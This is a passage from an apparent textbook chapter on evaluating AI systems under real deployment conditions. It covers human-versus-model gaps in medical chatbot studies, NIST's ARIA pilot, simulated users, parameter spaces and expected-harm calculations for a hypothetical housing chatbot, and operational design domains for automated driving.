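*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied that decision with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed which of five levels of care was right for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each case. Each participant imagined being the patient in at most two scenarios, and for each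 one chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to each model 60 times.

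| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right level of care, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Relevant condition, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition mentioned during a participant's conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

People using these models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The shortfall in naming conditions was statistically significant in all three groups. The shortfall in choosing the level of care was significant for GPT-4o and Command R+ but not for Llama 3.

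They also did no better than the control group. Chance could easily explain the small differences between the groups in choosing the level of care. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error on such a difference is between five and six percentage points, so the chatbots may have helped or harmed a little. The control group did better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so the benefit $U - W$ was negative for that task. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* puts the control group's success rate at more than 40%.

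The third row of the table helps show where the failure occurred. On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only about 69% in conversation with a participant. So roughly 26 points of the drop came from conversations where no relevant condition came up. At least another 34 points came from conversations where the model mentioned a relevant condition but the participant left it out of the final answer.

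Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person with gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The quality of the models' suggestions helps explain the later losses. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of them were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so their selection was barely more accurate than the models' whole list.

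Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario meant bleeding around the brain. It told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly. A frightened patient may not know to mention that detail, which a doctor would ask about because it matters.

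The 60-point gap for conditions probably overstates the problem. The researchers counted an answer as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours longer answers, and participants usually named just one or two conditions. For the level of care, everyone had to pick one of five options, and the average gap was about 12 points, which is still large but a fifth of the gap for conditions. The participants were also role-playing, so they had no pain to describe and nothing to lose by choosing badly. It is hard to say which way this biased the results.

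The models' scores on exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did when using them. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and the models mostly beat the 60% pass mark. Sometimes a model scored above 80% on the questions, but participants using it had a success rate below 20% on the matching scenario. Because the results were largely uncorrelated, a buyer can't predict how well people will do with a model by subtracting a fixed amount from its exam score.

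### A trial with the opposite result

People sometimes make good use of a model's knowledge. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, published in March 2026, reports a randomised trial in which 68 medical students diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without.

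The difference was greatest for granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. With a model, 85.3% of students got it right, and without one, nobody did.

Several things could explain why these students gained so much when the Oxford participants gained nothing. Medical students have some idea of which findings matter and which suggestions to discard. Their cases were also hard enough that most of the control group failed, which left more room for a model to help. Bean and colleagues had chosen common conditions and warned that their results might differ for rare ones. The students probably also used newer models. Because the two studies differ in all these ways, it is impossible to tell how much each difference contributed. The student trial also does not show that the problem has gone away for the general public.

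### NIST's ARIA pilot

The medical studies compare two or three ways of testing the same thing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, has tried to combine several methods in one evaluation. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot of this evaluation, ARIA 0.1, for which five organisations submitted seven AI applications.

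In the pilot's three scenarios, a *TV Spoilers* application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, a *Meal Planner* had to respect dietary needs, and a *Pathfinder* had to give accurate travel advice. These are harmless stand-ins for more serious problems. In the testing instructions published by NIST (2025), spoilers represent privileged content such as private or dangerous information, and unsuitable recipes represent the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.

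Testing took place at three levels. *Model testing* used a fixed script of prompts. In *red teaming*, people deliberately tried to make an application break its rules. In *field testing*, people used it for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a trip, and then filled in a questionnaire. None of these levels covers effects on society at large, which Weidinger and colleagues included in their three proposed layers.

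NIST scored the results with the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx, which runs from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a tree, with individual answers from the testers and from expert annotators who read the conversations at the bottom. CoRIx combines these answers into a score for each question, then into one score for testers and one for annotators, and then into a score for the testing level. In Pathfinder's red teaming, for example, the annotators' score of 3.52 and the testers' score of 2.24 average to 2.88. The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores, so a good result at one level doesn't offset a bad one at another.

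The scores for three of the applications were as follows:

| | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Pathfinder looked almost faultless in scripted tests, but when people used it, annotators found a lot of unnecessary information and some violations of its rules. Field testers of the TV application reported no spoilers but rated it poorly for helpfulness and completeness, perhaps because it avoided spoilers by saying too little.

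The meal planner did far better with people than in its scripted test. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: users may have missed faults that annotators caught, the application may struggle with single automated prompts, or the prompts may not resemble real use. When annotators read the field-test conversations, they gave a score of 3.56 (lower is better), which is higher than the users' 2.03 but still well below the scripted test's 6.30. Faults that users missed can therefore explain only part of the difference.

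The result may reflect a badly designed benchmark more than people making unusually good use of the system. All but one of the script's eight prompts ask how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a nut allergy, a $50 budget and "the more raw, the better". Two begin "Actually, this is what I meant", which would be confusing if the application could not see the earlier messages. Someone who wants a week of vegetarian dinners is asking for something rather different.

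The pilot could not show which application was safest. Each row of the table combines a different application with a different task, and the scores come with no estimate of uncertainty. User ratings came from only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. In a May 2024 overview, NIST had suggested that field testing might involve several thousand people.

The pilot's questionnaire asked how likely people were to cook the recommended meal, but nobody checked whether they cooked it or whether it made them ill. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls such later consequences second-order effects, as opposed to the immediate quality of an output, and argues that benchmarks are poorly suited to capturing them. Field testing can come closer to measuring them, but only if testers follow people for longer than one conversation. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual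 for others who want to run ARIA-style evaluations.

### Simulated users

Because recruiting people is slow, many testers have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o act as a patient without medical knowledge and consult the same three models about the same ten scenarios, for a total of 300 conversations.

The simulated patients did much better than the real participants. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. They were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

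A simulation that overestimates people's success could still be useful if the same scenarios were difficult for both simulated patients and people. To check this, the researchers fitted a line predicting people's success in each scenario from the simulated patients' success. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario ten points easier for simulated patients was also ten points easier for people. For the level of care, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three models. For conditions, they were all slightly below zero. Each line was fitted to only ten scenarios, so the slopes are imprecise, but even the upper ends of their margins of error are well below 1.

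*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or a shop while a language model plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customer instead, in the same 165 tasks and with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

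Differences between the simulated and real conversations may explain this. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulated customers tended to give their name, e-mail address and order number at once, while a real person might just ask for help with a return. People also complained more when things went wrong. The housing chatbot's task would similarly be easier if tenants gave every relevant fact in their first message.

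Sounding like a person and producing the right success rate are different achievements, however. Zhou and colleagues measured the second by sorting tasks into five groups by difficulty and comparing the agent's success with simulated and human customers in each:

$$ECE = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\left|\hat{p}_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat{p}_{\text{human}}(b)\right|$$

Here $|S_b|$ is the number of tasks in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of tasks, and the two $\hat{p}$ terms are the success rates. A value of 0.1 means the rates differ by ten percentage points on average. GPT-4o's value was 0.096, not much worse than the 0.081 between different groups of people. But its style was among the least human. It scored 31.5 out of 100 for similarity, compared with 87.4 between groups of people.

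This is encouraging for testers who only want a rough success rate. But if simulated customers fail on one task and real customers fail on another of similar difficulty, the errors cancel out within the group. A developer can therefore use a simulator with a low $ECE$ and still look for the wrong faults, which would fit the weak slopes in the Oxford study.

Making simulators more realistic is difficult. Zhou and colleagues wrote a new prompt for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned about real customers and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features of the model's messages became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its $ECE$ rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people also failed to match real people.

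*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares the whole range of behaviour among real and simulated users, since a simulator that matches the average customer may still leave out the angry or confused ones. For *SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for testing medical triage chatbots, partners with access to deployed chatbots helped check the simulated characters against the populations those chatbots serve. This seems a better starting point than telling a model to be a patient, but testers still need to compare the simulated conversations with real ones to find out whether it worked.

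Zhou and colleagues advise using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard. If the ranking of two agents changes when people replace the simulators, the simulated ranking was unreliable. The city could compare two candidate chatbots this way, running thousands of simulated conversations and a few dozen real ones.

The city would also have to decide who judges success. τ-bench normally checks whether the database ends up in the expected state, but human customers often disagreed with this check. They considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed it successful, and 33% of those that passed it unsuccessful or only partly successful. Sometimes the customers were probably right, because the check cannot distinguish a failure from a correct refusal. But customers cannot see the database. A resident might be pleased to read that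 the chatbot has passed her case to an officer, even though the handover failed. The city should record both her opinion and what reached the mailbox.

### Cost, age and transfer

Testing with people can be cheaper than its reputation suggests. Bean and colleagues paid each of their 1,298 participants £2.25, or about £2,900 in total. That figure excludes platform fees, seven doctors' time, three small pilot studies and the researchers' work, and an online study with imaginary patients is much easier to arrange than one in a working clinic. Still, a company with the money to build a medical chatbot can afford to repeat the experiment.

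The age of the data is a bigger difficulty. The researchers finished collecting it in October 2024, but *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* did not appear online until 9 February 2026. By then, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with newer models. Today's models may well ask better questions and give clearer advice, so the 34.5% figure is not a reliable description of current chatbots.

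We also can't assume that the gap has closed. A model with more medical knowledge raises $A$, but $U$ rises only if patients give it the right information and act on its answers. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether benchmark gains will carry over to real users or just widen the gap. They have published their scenarios and data, so other researchers can run the same test on current models without repeating the preparation, which is the slow part.

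Results for the same model may also not hold from one place to another. The benefit $U - W$ depends on what people would otherwise have done. Many people in the Oxford control group used the National Health Service's website, which is free and written for patients. In a country without a comparable site, $W$ might be much lower, and the same chatbot with the same faults could be a real improvement. Zhou and colleagues caution that their participants came from one mostly English-speaking American population, and that other settings need their own comparisons.

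The city therefore needs its own $W$ for the housing chatbot. It could give written cases to 200 residents, half with the chatbot and half with the current leaflets and phone line, and count how many choose the right next step. If each resident took one case, the margin of error would be up to 14 points either way. The city could then detect a chatbot that leaves residents much worse off, but it could not reliably tell which of two similar chatbots is better.

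## Deployment conditions as a parameter space

An experiment with 200 residents gives the city a success rate only for the people and cases tested. To judge how widely that rate applies, the city has to state conditions such as which languages the residents used, how much they told the chatbot, and whether the policy documents were current. If testers name each condition and list its possible values, they can see which combinations they haven't tried.

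### Parameters, values and test points

A *parameter* is one feature of the inputs or the context that can vary, such as the resident's language. (Machine-learning researchers also use the word for the weights inside a neural network, which is a different meaning.) If there are $k$ parameters and $V_i$ is the set of values that the $i$th can take, the *parameter space* is

$$\mathcal{X} = \{(x_1, \ldots, x_k) : x_i \in V_i \text{ for every } i, \text{ and no rule forbids the combination}\}$$

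A *test point* $x$ is one member of this set, with a value fixed for every parameter. A space for the housing chatbot could have ten parameters with four values each:

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Language | English; Polish; Somali; a mixture |
| Knowledge of the rules | none; some; good; confident but wrong |
| Household type | one adult; couple; family with children; unrelated adults sharing |
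| Kind of request | whether they qualify; which papers to send; a change in circumstances; a threatened eviction |
| Completeness of the facts given | complete; one important fact missing; most facts missing; facts that conflict |
| Distress | calm; worried; angry; in crisis |
| Conversation length (resident's messages) | 1; 2 to 5; 6 to 20; more than 20 |
| State of the retrieved documents | current; out of date; old and new versions together; nothing found |
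| Actions allowed | answer only; also pass cases to staff; also fill in forms; also submit forms |
| Staff checking | none; a weekly sample; every conversation by the next day; every reply before the resident sees it |

At one test point, a worried Somali-speaking parent with some knowledge of the rules asks about a change in circumstances, leaves out one important fact and sends three messages. The search returns last year's rules, the chatbot can answer questions but not take actions, and nobody checks what it writes. Ten parameters with four values each give $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ such points.

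Every combination in this table is possible, though some are odd. Other values could require a rule to exclude impossible combinations. For example, if one value for staff checking were "only the cases passed to staff", it could not occur with a chatbot that only answers, because that chatbot passes no cases on. Excluding that pair of values would remove $4^8 = 65{,}536$ test points, one for each combination of the other eight parameters.

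The city decides which actions to allow and how much staff check, and it can keep its documents current, but it can't control the language, beliefs and distress that residents bring. Varying the city's choices in a test can show whether more checking is worth the cost. Varying the other parameters shows whom the chatbot serves badly, and may persuade the city to limit its safety claim to part of the parameter space. Engineers call that part an operational design domain.

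### From a test point to expected harm

Let $f(x)$ be the chance that a conversation at test point $x$ fails, meaning that the chatbot gives wrong advice or takes a wrong action. This is a probability partly because the model selects words at random, and partly because a test point does not fix what the resident types. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates how often people make a request from how often they put it in each particular way. If $K(w \mid x)$ is the share of conversations at $x$ with wording $w$, and $g(w, x)$ is the chance of failure with that wording, then

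$$f(x) = \sum_{w} K(w \mid x)\, g(w, x)$$

Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. The model is old and this was the largest difference they found, so the result is weak evidence of the typical effect today. But because wording can affect accuracy, a tester who tries only one wording at each test point measures performance for that wording, not $f(x)$.

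The *deployment distribution* $p(x)$ is the share of real conversations that occur at $x$. The shares add up to 1 over the whole space. The city usually can't calculate them by multiplying the frequencies of the separate values. If 5% of conversations are about eviction and 5% involve a resident in crisis, multiplying gives 0.25% for conversations with both. But if most residents in crisis are in crisis because of an eviction, the true figure could be 4%, sixteen times as high.

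The *severity* $c(x)$ is the average harm that follows a failure at $x$, and it also depends on the conditions. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot spilling water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance.

The formula for expected harm follows in two steps. A conversation at $x$ fails with probability $f(x)$, and each failure does $c(x)$ harm on average, so the average harm of a conversation at $x$ is $f(x)c(x)$. Conversations occur at $x$ with probability $p(x)$, so the average over all conversations is

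$$E[H] = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} p(x)\, f(x)\, c(x)$$

Multiplying by the number of conversations in a year gives the expected harm for the year. If there are several kinds of failure, each with its own $f_i(x)$ and $c_i(x)$, the city can replace $f(x)c(x)$ with the sum of $f_i(x)c_i(x)$. This sum connects the formula to the risk triplets, whose likelihoods and consequences also depend on the conditions of use. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, likewise defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm.

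*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, splits severity further into the chance that a failure leads to harm and how bad that harm is. Staff checking mostly affects the chance of harm, since an officer who catches a wrong answer prevents the harm without making the chatbot more accurate.

However, the city should not lower $c(x)$ just because an officer is supposed to check. Srivastava gives credit for human review only after it has been tested with planted errors and a realistic workload. In a hypothetical example, harm follows 12 of 40 failures without a safeguard and 1 of 80 with it. The raw rates suggest a 96% reduction. Srivastava cautiously compares the highest plausible rate with the safeguard to the lowest plausible rate without it, which supports a reduction of only 59%. Nobody has yet shown that the whole procedure leads to better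 decisions, but this part is ordinary statistics and the city could use it now.

The formula also leaves out harm from conversations without a failure, which can occur. For example, the chatbot may correctly tell a man that he has to repay £900, and he may skip meals to do it. Srivastava keeps harm from intended behaviour in a separate sum, which seems right, because making the chatbot more accurate would not reduce that harm.

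### Size, rate and worst case

The *failure region* is the set of test points at which the system fails more often than is acceptable. Its size is different from the failure rate in use, though the two are easy to confuse, and neither shows how bad the worst case is. The table divides the chatbot's parameter space into four groups and gives invented figures for 100,000 conversations a year.

| Group of test points | Number of points | Conversations | Chance of failure | Average harm per failure | Harm in a year |
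|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed languages; old and new documents together | 65,536 | 180 | 50% | £20 | £1,800 |
| Calm English speaker reports a change, omits one fact, sends 2 to 5 messages | 1,024 | 10,000 | 20% | £9 | £18,000 |
| Eviction, resident in crisis, most facts missing, no documents found, chatbot can pass cases on, nobody checks | 256 | 20 | 10% | £2,000 | £4,000 |
| Everything else | 981,760 | 89,800 | 0.5% | £2 | £898 |

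The middle two rows fit the city's earlier estimates. In the second row, one failure in 100 leads to a £900 overpayment, or twenty overpayments a year. In the third row, one failure in ten causes a resident to lose their home, which happens once every five years, with £20,000 in costs.

Suppose the city accepts a failure rate of up to 5% at any test point. The first three groups then make up the failure region, which covers 6.4% of the space. The failure rate in use is

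$$\sum_{x} p(x) f(x) = \frac{90 + 2{,}000 + 2 + 449}{100{,}000} \approx 2.5\%$$

The mixed-language group contains 98% of the failure region but produces under 4% of the failures. If the contractor repaired this group so that it failed as rarely as everything else, the region would shrink to 0.12% of the space, but the failure rate would fall only from 2.54% to 2.45%. Repairing the second group instead would leave the region almost as large but cut the failure rate to 0.59%.

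Zhao gives a similar example from ordinary software. In a study of nine large IBM products, Adams found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these faults prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

The size of the failure region is also a weak measure because it depends on how testers divide up the values. If they split "a mixture" of languages into three values, say English with Polish, English with Somali, and other mixtures, the mixed-language group grows from 6.25% to 12.5% of the space. The failure rate in use stays the same, because the chatbot and the residents haven't changed and the same 180 conversations are just spread over more test points. A contractor's report that the chatbot "works in 94% of conditions" therefore tells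 the city very little unless it includes the list of values used.

Residents may still have good reason to care about the mixed-language group. The average failure rate is 2.5%, but a person who always writes in a mixture of languages, in an office that hasn't cleared out its old documents, faces a rate of 50%.

The worst case measures severity. Here it is the eviction group, where a failure costs £2,000 on average. That group accounts for fewer than one failure in 1,000 but 16% of the expected harm. If half as many residents faced eviction, the group's contribution to expected harm would halve, but the worst case would be just as bad. The £2,000 average also hides a more severe outcome, since nine failures in ten cost nothing and the tenth costs £20,000. Srivastava would also object to putting a price on a home, and recommends assessing such harms separately. The city could calculate the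 expected harm once in pounds and once in homes lost.

Multiplying the overall failure rate by the average severity underestimates the expected harm in this example. The failure rate is 2.54% and the average severity across all conversations is £3.13, which gives 8p per conversation, but the correct figure is 25p. The difference arises because failures are concentrated where they do more damage, and only the sum over test points takes account of this.

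Expected harm is the same whether twenty failures happen over a year or on one morning. An office of six people might cope with twenty failures spread over a year but not with twenty at once, which could happen if one outdated document misled twenty residents. Srivastava therefore also asks for a *stressed* loss, which means assuming a severe but plausible event, without estimating its probability, and working out whether the organisation could withstand it. The city could suppose that the handover fails for a week in which many tenants have hearings, and check who would notice.

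### Three neighbouring ideas

The parameter space is much smaller than the set of all possible texts, with about a million test points compared with some $10^{74}$ twenty-word messages. Each test point covers many texts, but the space isn't just a coarser version of that set, because the same text can also belong to many test points. For example, a user could send "Do I have to tell you about my new job?" whether the search returns this year's rules or last year's, and whether or not an officer will read the reply. A tester who only collects messages cannot vary those conditions.

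The idea of a deployment distribution comes from software engineering, where it is called the *operational profile*. John Musa, an engineer at Bell Labs, and his colleagues developed the concept in the 1980s to make tests as realistic as possible (Musa 1996, *The Operational Profile*). In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) define it as a program's inputs together with their relative frequencies. Because nobody can try every input, they recommend choosing test cases in proportion to how often they occur in use. Testers can then use statistics to estimate how often the program is likely to fail.

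Musa's example in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* is a service that forwards phone calls. Processing fax calls made up 17% of the service's use, so testers gave it 85 of the 500 test cases. Within each operation, they chose among the classes of input with equal probability, which would suit the chatbot badly. If threatened evictions made up 2% of requests, they would get ten of 500 tests, and the resident would be calm in about a quarter of those, although few people facing eviction are calm.

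A profile records how often things happen, while a parameter space also includes what has not happened yet. If no resident has written in Somali, a profile taken from the logs gives Somali a frequency of zero, and a tester who follows it will never try the language. Musa and Ackerman's profile also describes the program's inputs, whereas $p(x)$ covers staff checking after the chatbot has answered. Zhao's version also includes relevant operating conditions.

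Frequencies are harder to estimate than to define. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) divides the requests to a system of language models into groups of similar difficulty and estimates each group's share from usage logs. The city's logs would record language and conversation length, but not how many residents are confident and wrong. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) had no real usage data, so it used the sizes of benchmark datasets instead. Its results still show how much the mix of requests matters. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. By simple weighted average, a user who asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get correct answers 87% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix would get them 59% of the time.

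The third idea is the closest in name to a parameter space. In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose a "test space" for AI systems such as self-driving cars. They criticize developers for waiting for an error, patching it and waiting for the next one. In 2023, a car in driver-assistance mode hit a parked fire engine with its lights flashing. In 2025, the same system failed near a parked school bus with its lights on. Chang and colleagues think the developer had fixed the first error too narrowly, because the underlying condition was a public service vehicle stopped in traffic with people nearby. They infer this from news reports, so the diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed.

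Developers would build a test space of such conditions from safety requirements and driving manuals before collecting any data from the system. They would then locate each new error in the space and repair the system for the whole condition. Chang and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, when this takes fewer rounds of repair than patching.

Both kinds of space describe conditions instead of individual failures, but Chang and colleagues leave open what the coordinates are. They could be named values, as in the chatbot's table, or numbers that a neural network has learned. Learned numbers can place similar conditions close together, but a city official may not be able to tell what any of them means. Chang and colleagues' space is also meant mainly to guide repairs. They suggest weighting conditions by frequency to decide how strongly each should influence an update, but they do not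 combine the weights with failure rates and severities to estimate harm. They also concede that a badly designed test space does no better than patching, because if every error has its own condition, repairing the condition is the same as repairing the error.

### Can a list describe the context?

All of this assumes that testers can describe a context as a list. Official definitions make this seem possible. NIST's glossary for its ARIA pilot, which borrows from an international usability standard, defines context as a combination of users, goals, tasks, resources and several kinds of environment, including technical and cultural ones. The chatbot's ten parameters are a shorter list of this kind.

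In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (2004), Dourish argued against this assumption. He criticized designers of "context-aware" devices, which sense facts such as the user's location and adjust to them. He found four beliefs behind their work: that context is a kind of information, that designers can say in advance what it includes, that what it includes stays the same from one occasion to the next, and that it is separate from the activity within it.

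Dourish rejects all four, drawing on sociologists who study how people make sense of everyday situations. In his view, a fact becomes context for a particular activity, on a particular occasion, only when the people involved treat it as relevant. He imagines two people talking about a book. Their location is background until one of them remarks that the place is too public, and then it becomes the topic. He concludes that people produce context as they interact, and that a designer who tries to record it beforehand has misunderstood what it is.

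The chatbot example supports his argument. A calm resident asks the chatbot which papers to send. It mentions a deadline, and she realises that the deadline passed last week. She is now in crisis and asking about an appeal. The chatbot's reply has changed the values of two parameters, her emotional state and the subject of her request. Her distress arose during the conversation, so it can't be treated as a condition fixed beforehand.

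Household type has the same problem. Her brother has slept on the sofa since March. Whether he "lives there" affects her benefit, but she had never thought about it until the chatbot asked. Her answer may depend on how the chatbot words the question and what she thinks the office will do with the reply. The table has values for "one adult" and "unrelated adults sharing", but her household doesn't clearly belong to either until someone decides how to classify her brother.

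Testers can answer part of the objection with a longer description that records distress at each message instead of once, so that a test point includes a path such as calm, calm, worried, in crisis. With four values and five messages, this single parameter already has $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible paths. The longer description captures values that change during a conversation, but it still leaves out the brother, because nobody knew in advance that he would matter.

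A better reply is that a test plan only has to divide conversations in a way that helps predict where the chatbot fails, which it can do without defining context. If residents who leave out an important fact get wrong answers four times as often as those who don't, the city should know, even though "important fact" is a crude label for something people work out as they talk. The Oxford study's participants often left symptoms out of their first message, and a tester can reproduce that without a theory of why they did. Dourish himself writes that context matters "a great deal", but he objects to the belief that a predefined list captures it.

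Zhao suggests judging the list by whether it helps predict what happens in later use. Musa set a lower bar, writing that an operational profile with errors is far better than none. He taught courses in the method, so he was not a neutral judge, and a profile with bad enough errors could mislead. But the alternative to an imperfect list is usually a set of quickly written test questions with unstated assumptions about who is asking, rather than a rich understanding of each conversation.

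Practitioners already work with partial descriptions of deployment conditions. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) gave experts in financial services a worksheet covering the use case, the sector, the direct and indirect users, the intended outcomes, the expected impacts and the measures of success. A language model and human reviewers used the answers to produce 107 detailed scenarios for testing. A short form can therefore generate many specific tests, but the paper doesn't show whether those tests find the failures that matter.

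A test point still leaves out everything the list doesn't mention, so $f(x)$ is an average over those things and can change when they do. Suppose the chatbot fails 25% of the time when residents use it alone and 5% of the time when a friend helps them. If half the participants in a test bring a friend, the city measures a failure rate of 15%. If only one resident in ten has help in real use, the rate is 23%, even though the test point is the same. Dourish's argument is a good reason to expect such surprises and to read some of the conversations as well as count failures.

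### Power, trust and feedback

Some features of a deployment are harder to express as parameters than others. One is the imbalance of power between the office and a resident, whose rent money the office can stop. If she fears that mentioning a new job will start an investigation, she may leave it out, and the test will record "one important fact missing" as though she had forgotten it. Testers could add a parameter for fear of the office, but volunteers with nothing to lose would have trouble acting it out.

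Power also affects what the listed values mean. "Every reply before the resident sees it" sounds like strong checking, but an officer whose manager complains about delays may approve everything. Srivastava gives no credit for a reviewer who cannot block or reverse the action. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure and how severe it is. If the city alone fills in $c(x)$, an overpayment that costs the office £900 may count for more than an underpayment that costs a family the same amount. The formula can be computed with either set of numbers, so its result doesn't show whose losses are missing.

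Trust is difficult to set as a test condition because it depends on past experience. A resident who got a wrong answer in May may ignore a correct one in June. Testers can instead set whether the resident has had a wrong answer before. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, recommend similar substitutes for large groups of interacting AI agents. For example, they would represent autonomy by how many actions an agent may take or how often the platform audits it. They also say that nobody can reliably infer a group's behaviour from its individual members. The same difficulty arises with residents, because setting each person's trust separately leaves out what they tell one another about whether the chatbot is any good.

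Feedback can change $p(x)$, which the formula treats as given. Suppose the ripple effect of the word "eviction" raises the number of such conversations from 20 a year to 400, mostly from residents who are not about to lose their homes. The average harm per failure then falls, but the officers have twenty times as many urgent cases to read, and the few people with a hearing in the morning wait longer for help. Both $p(x)$ and $c(x)$ have changed, even if the chatbot's answers have not, so the city's estimate of expected harm is out of date.

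## Limiting the conditions a safety claim covers

The city can claim that its chatbot is safe in some conditions, rather than at all of the million or so test points, and arrange for something else to happen in the other conditions. Companies that build self-driving vehicles already do this.

### Where an automated car may drive

An *operational design domain* is the stated conditions under which engineers designed a system to work and claim it is safe. In automated driving, a domain usually limits the type of road, the weather, the speed and the surrounding traffic. For example, the first version of UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, was adopted in 2020 and let such a car drive itself at up to 60 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A manufacturer can exclude further conditions,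 such as heavy rain.

The regulation also requires the car to prompt the driver to take over when it is about to leave its domain, and to keep driving in the meantime. If the driver hasn't responded after at least ten seconds, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. Engineers call the resulting state a *minimal risk condition*. A driverless taxi has to reach this state by itself.

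All of this depends on the car detecting the limit. The end of the motorway is on the map, so the car can warn the driver early, but fog can appear within seconds. A limit that neither the car nor its operator can detect gives little protection, even if the manual states it clearly.

### From a description to a single test

Engineers turn a domain into tests in steps. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer proposed a widely used scheme for this in 2018. It starts with a *functional* scenario, which describes a situation in words, such as a slower car moving into the lane just ahead. A *logical* scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges, such as 0 to 60 km/h for each car's speed and 2 to 50 metres for the gap between them. A *concrete* scenario fixes one value for each parameter, which makes it a test point.

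The choice of values can decide the result. Suppose that the automated car is faster by $v$, the gap is $d$, and the brakes take effect after a delay $\tau$. The car uses up $v\tau$ of the gap before it starts to slow down, so it has to lose its extra speed within the remaining $d - v\tau$. If the other car keeps a steady speed, the braking required is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(d - v\tau)}$$

With a speed difference of 20 km/h, a delay of half a second and a gap of 12 metres, the car has to brake at 1.7 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. With a gap of 5 metres, it has to brake at 6.9 m/s², which is an emergency stop on a dry road and may be impossible on a wet one. Both tests are cut-ins, so a report that the car "handled a cut-in" is not very informative without the numbers. Because braking depends on the road surface, a domain that includes rain also needs different tests from one that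 excludes it.

For the chatbot, "a resident reports a new job and leaves something out" is a functional scenario. The tester then lists the possible languages, missing facts and states of the documents, and picks one combination. Unlike the driving engineer, the tester still has to write the resident's message, and the wording may affect the answer.

### Known and unknown hazards

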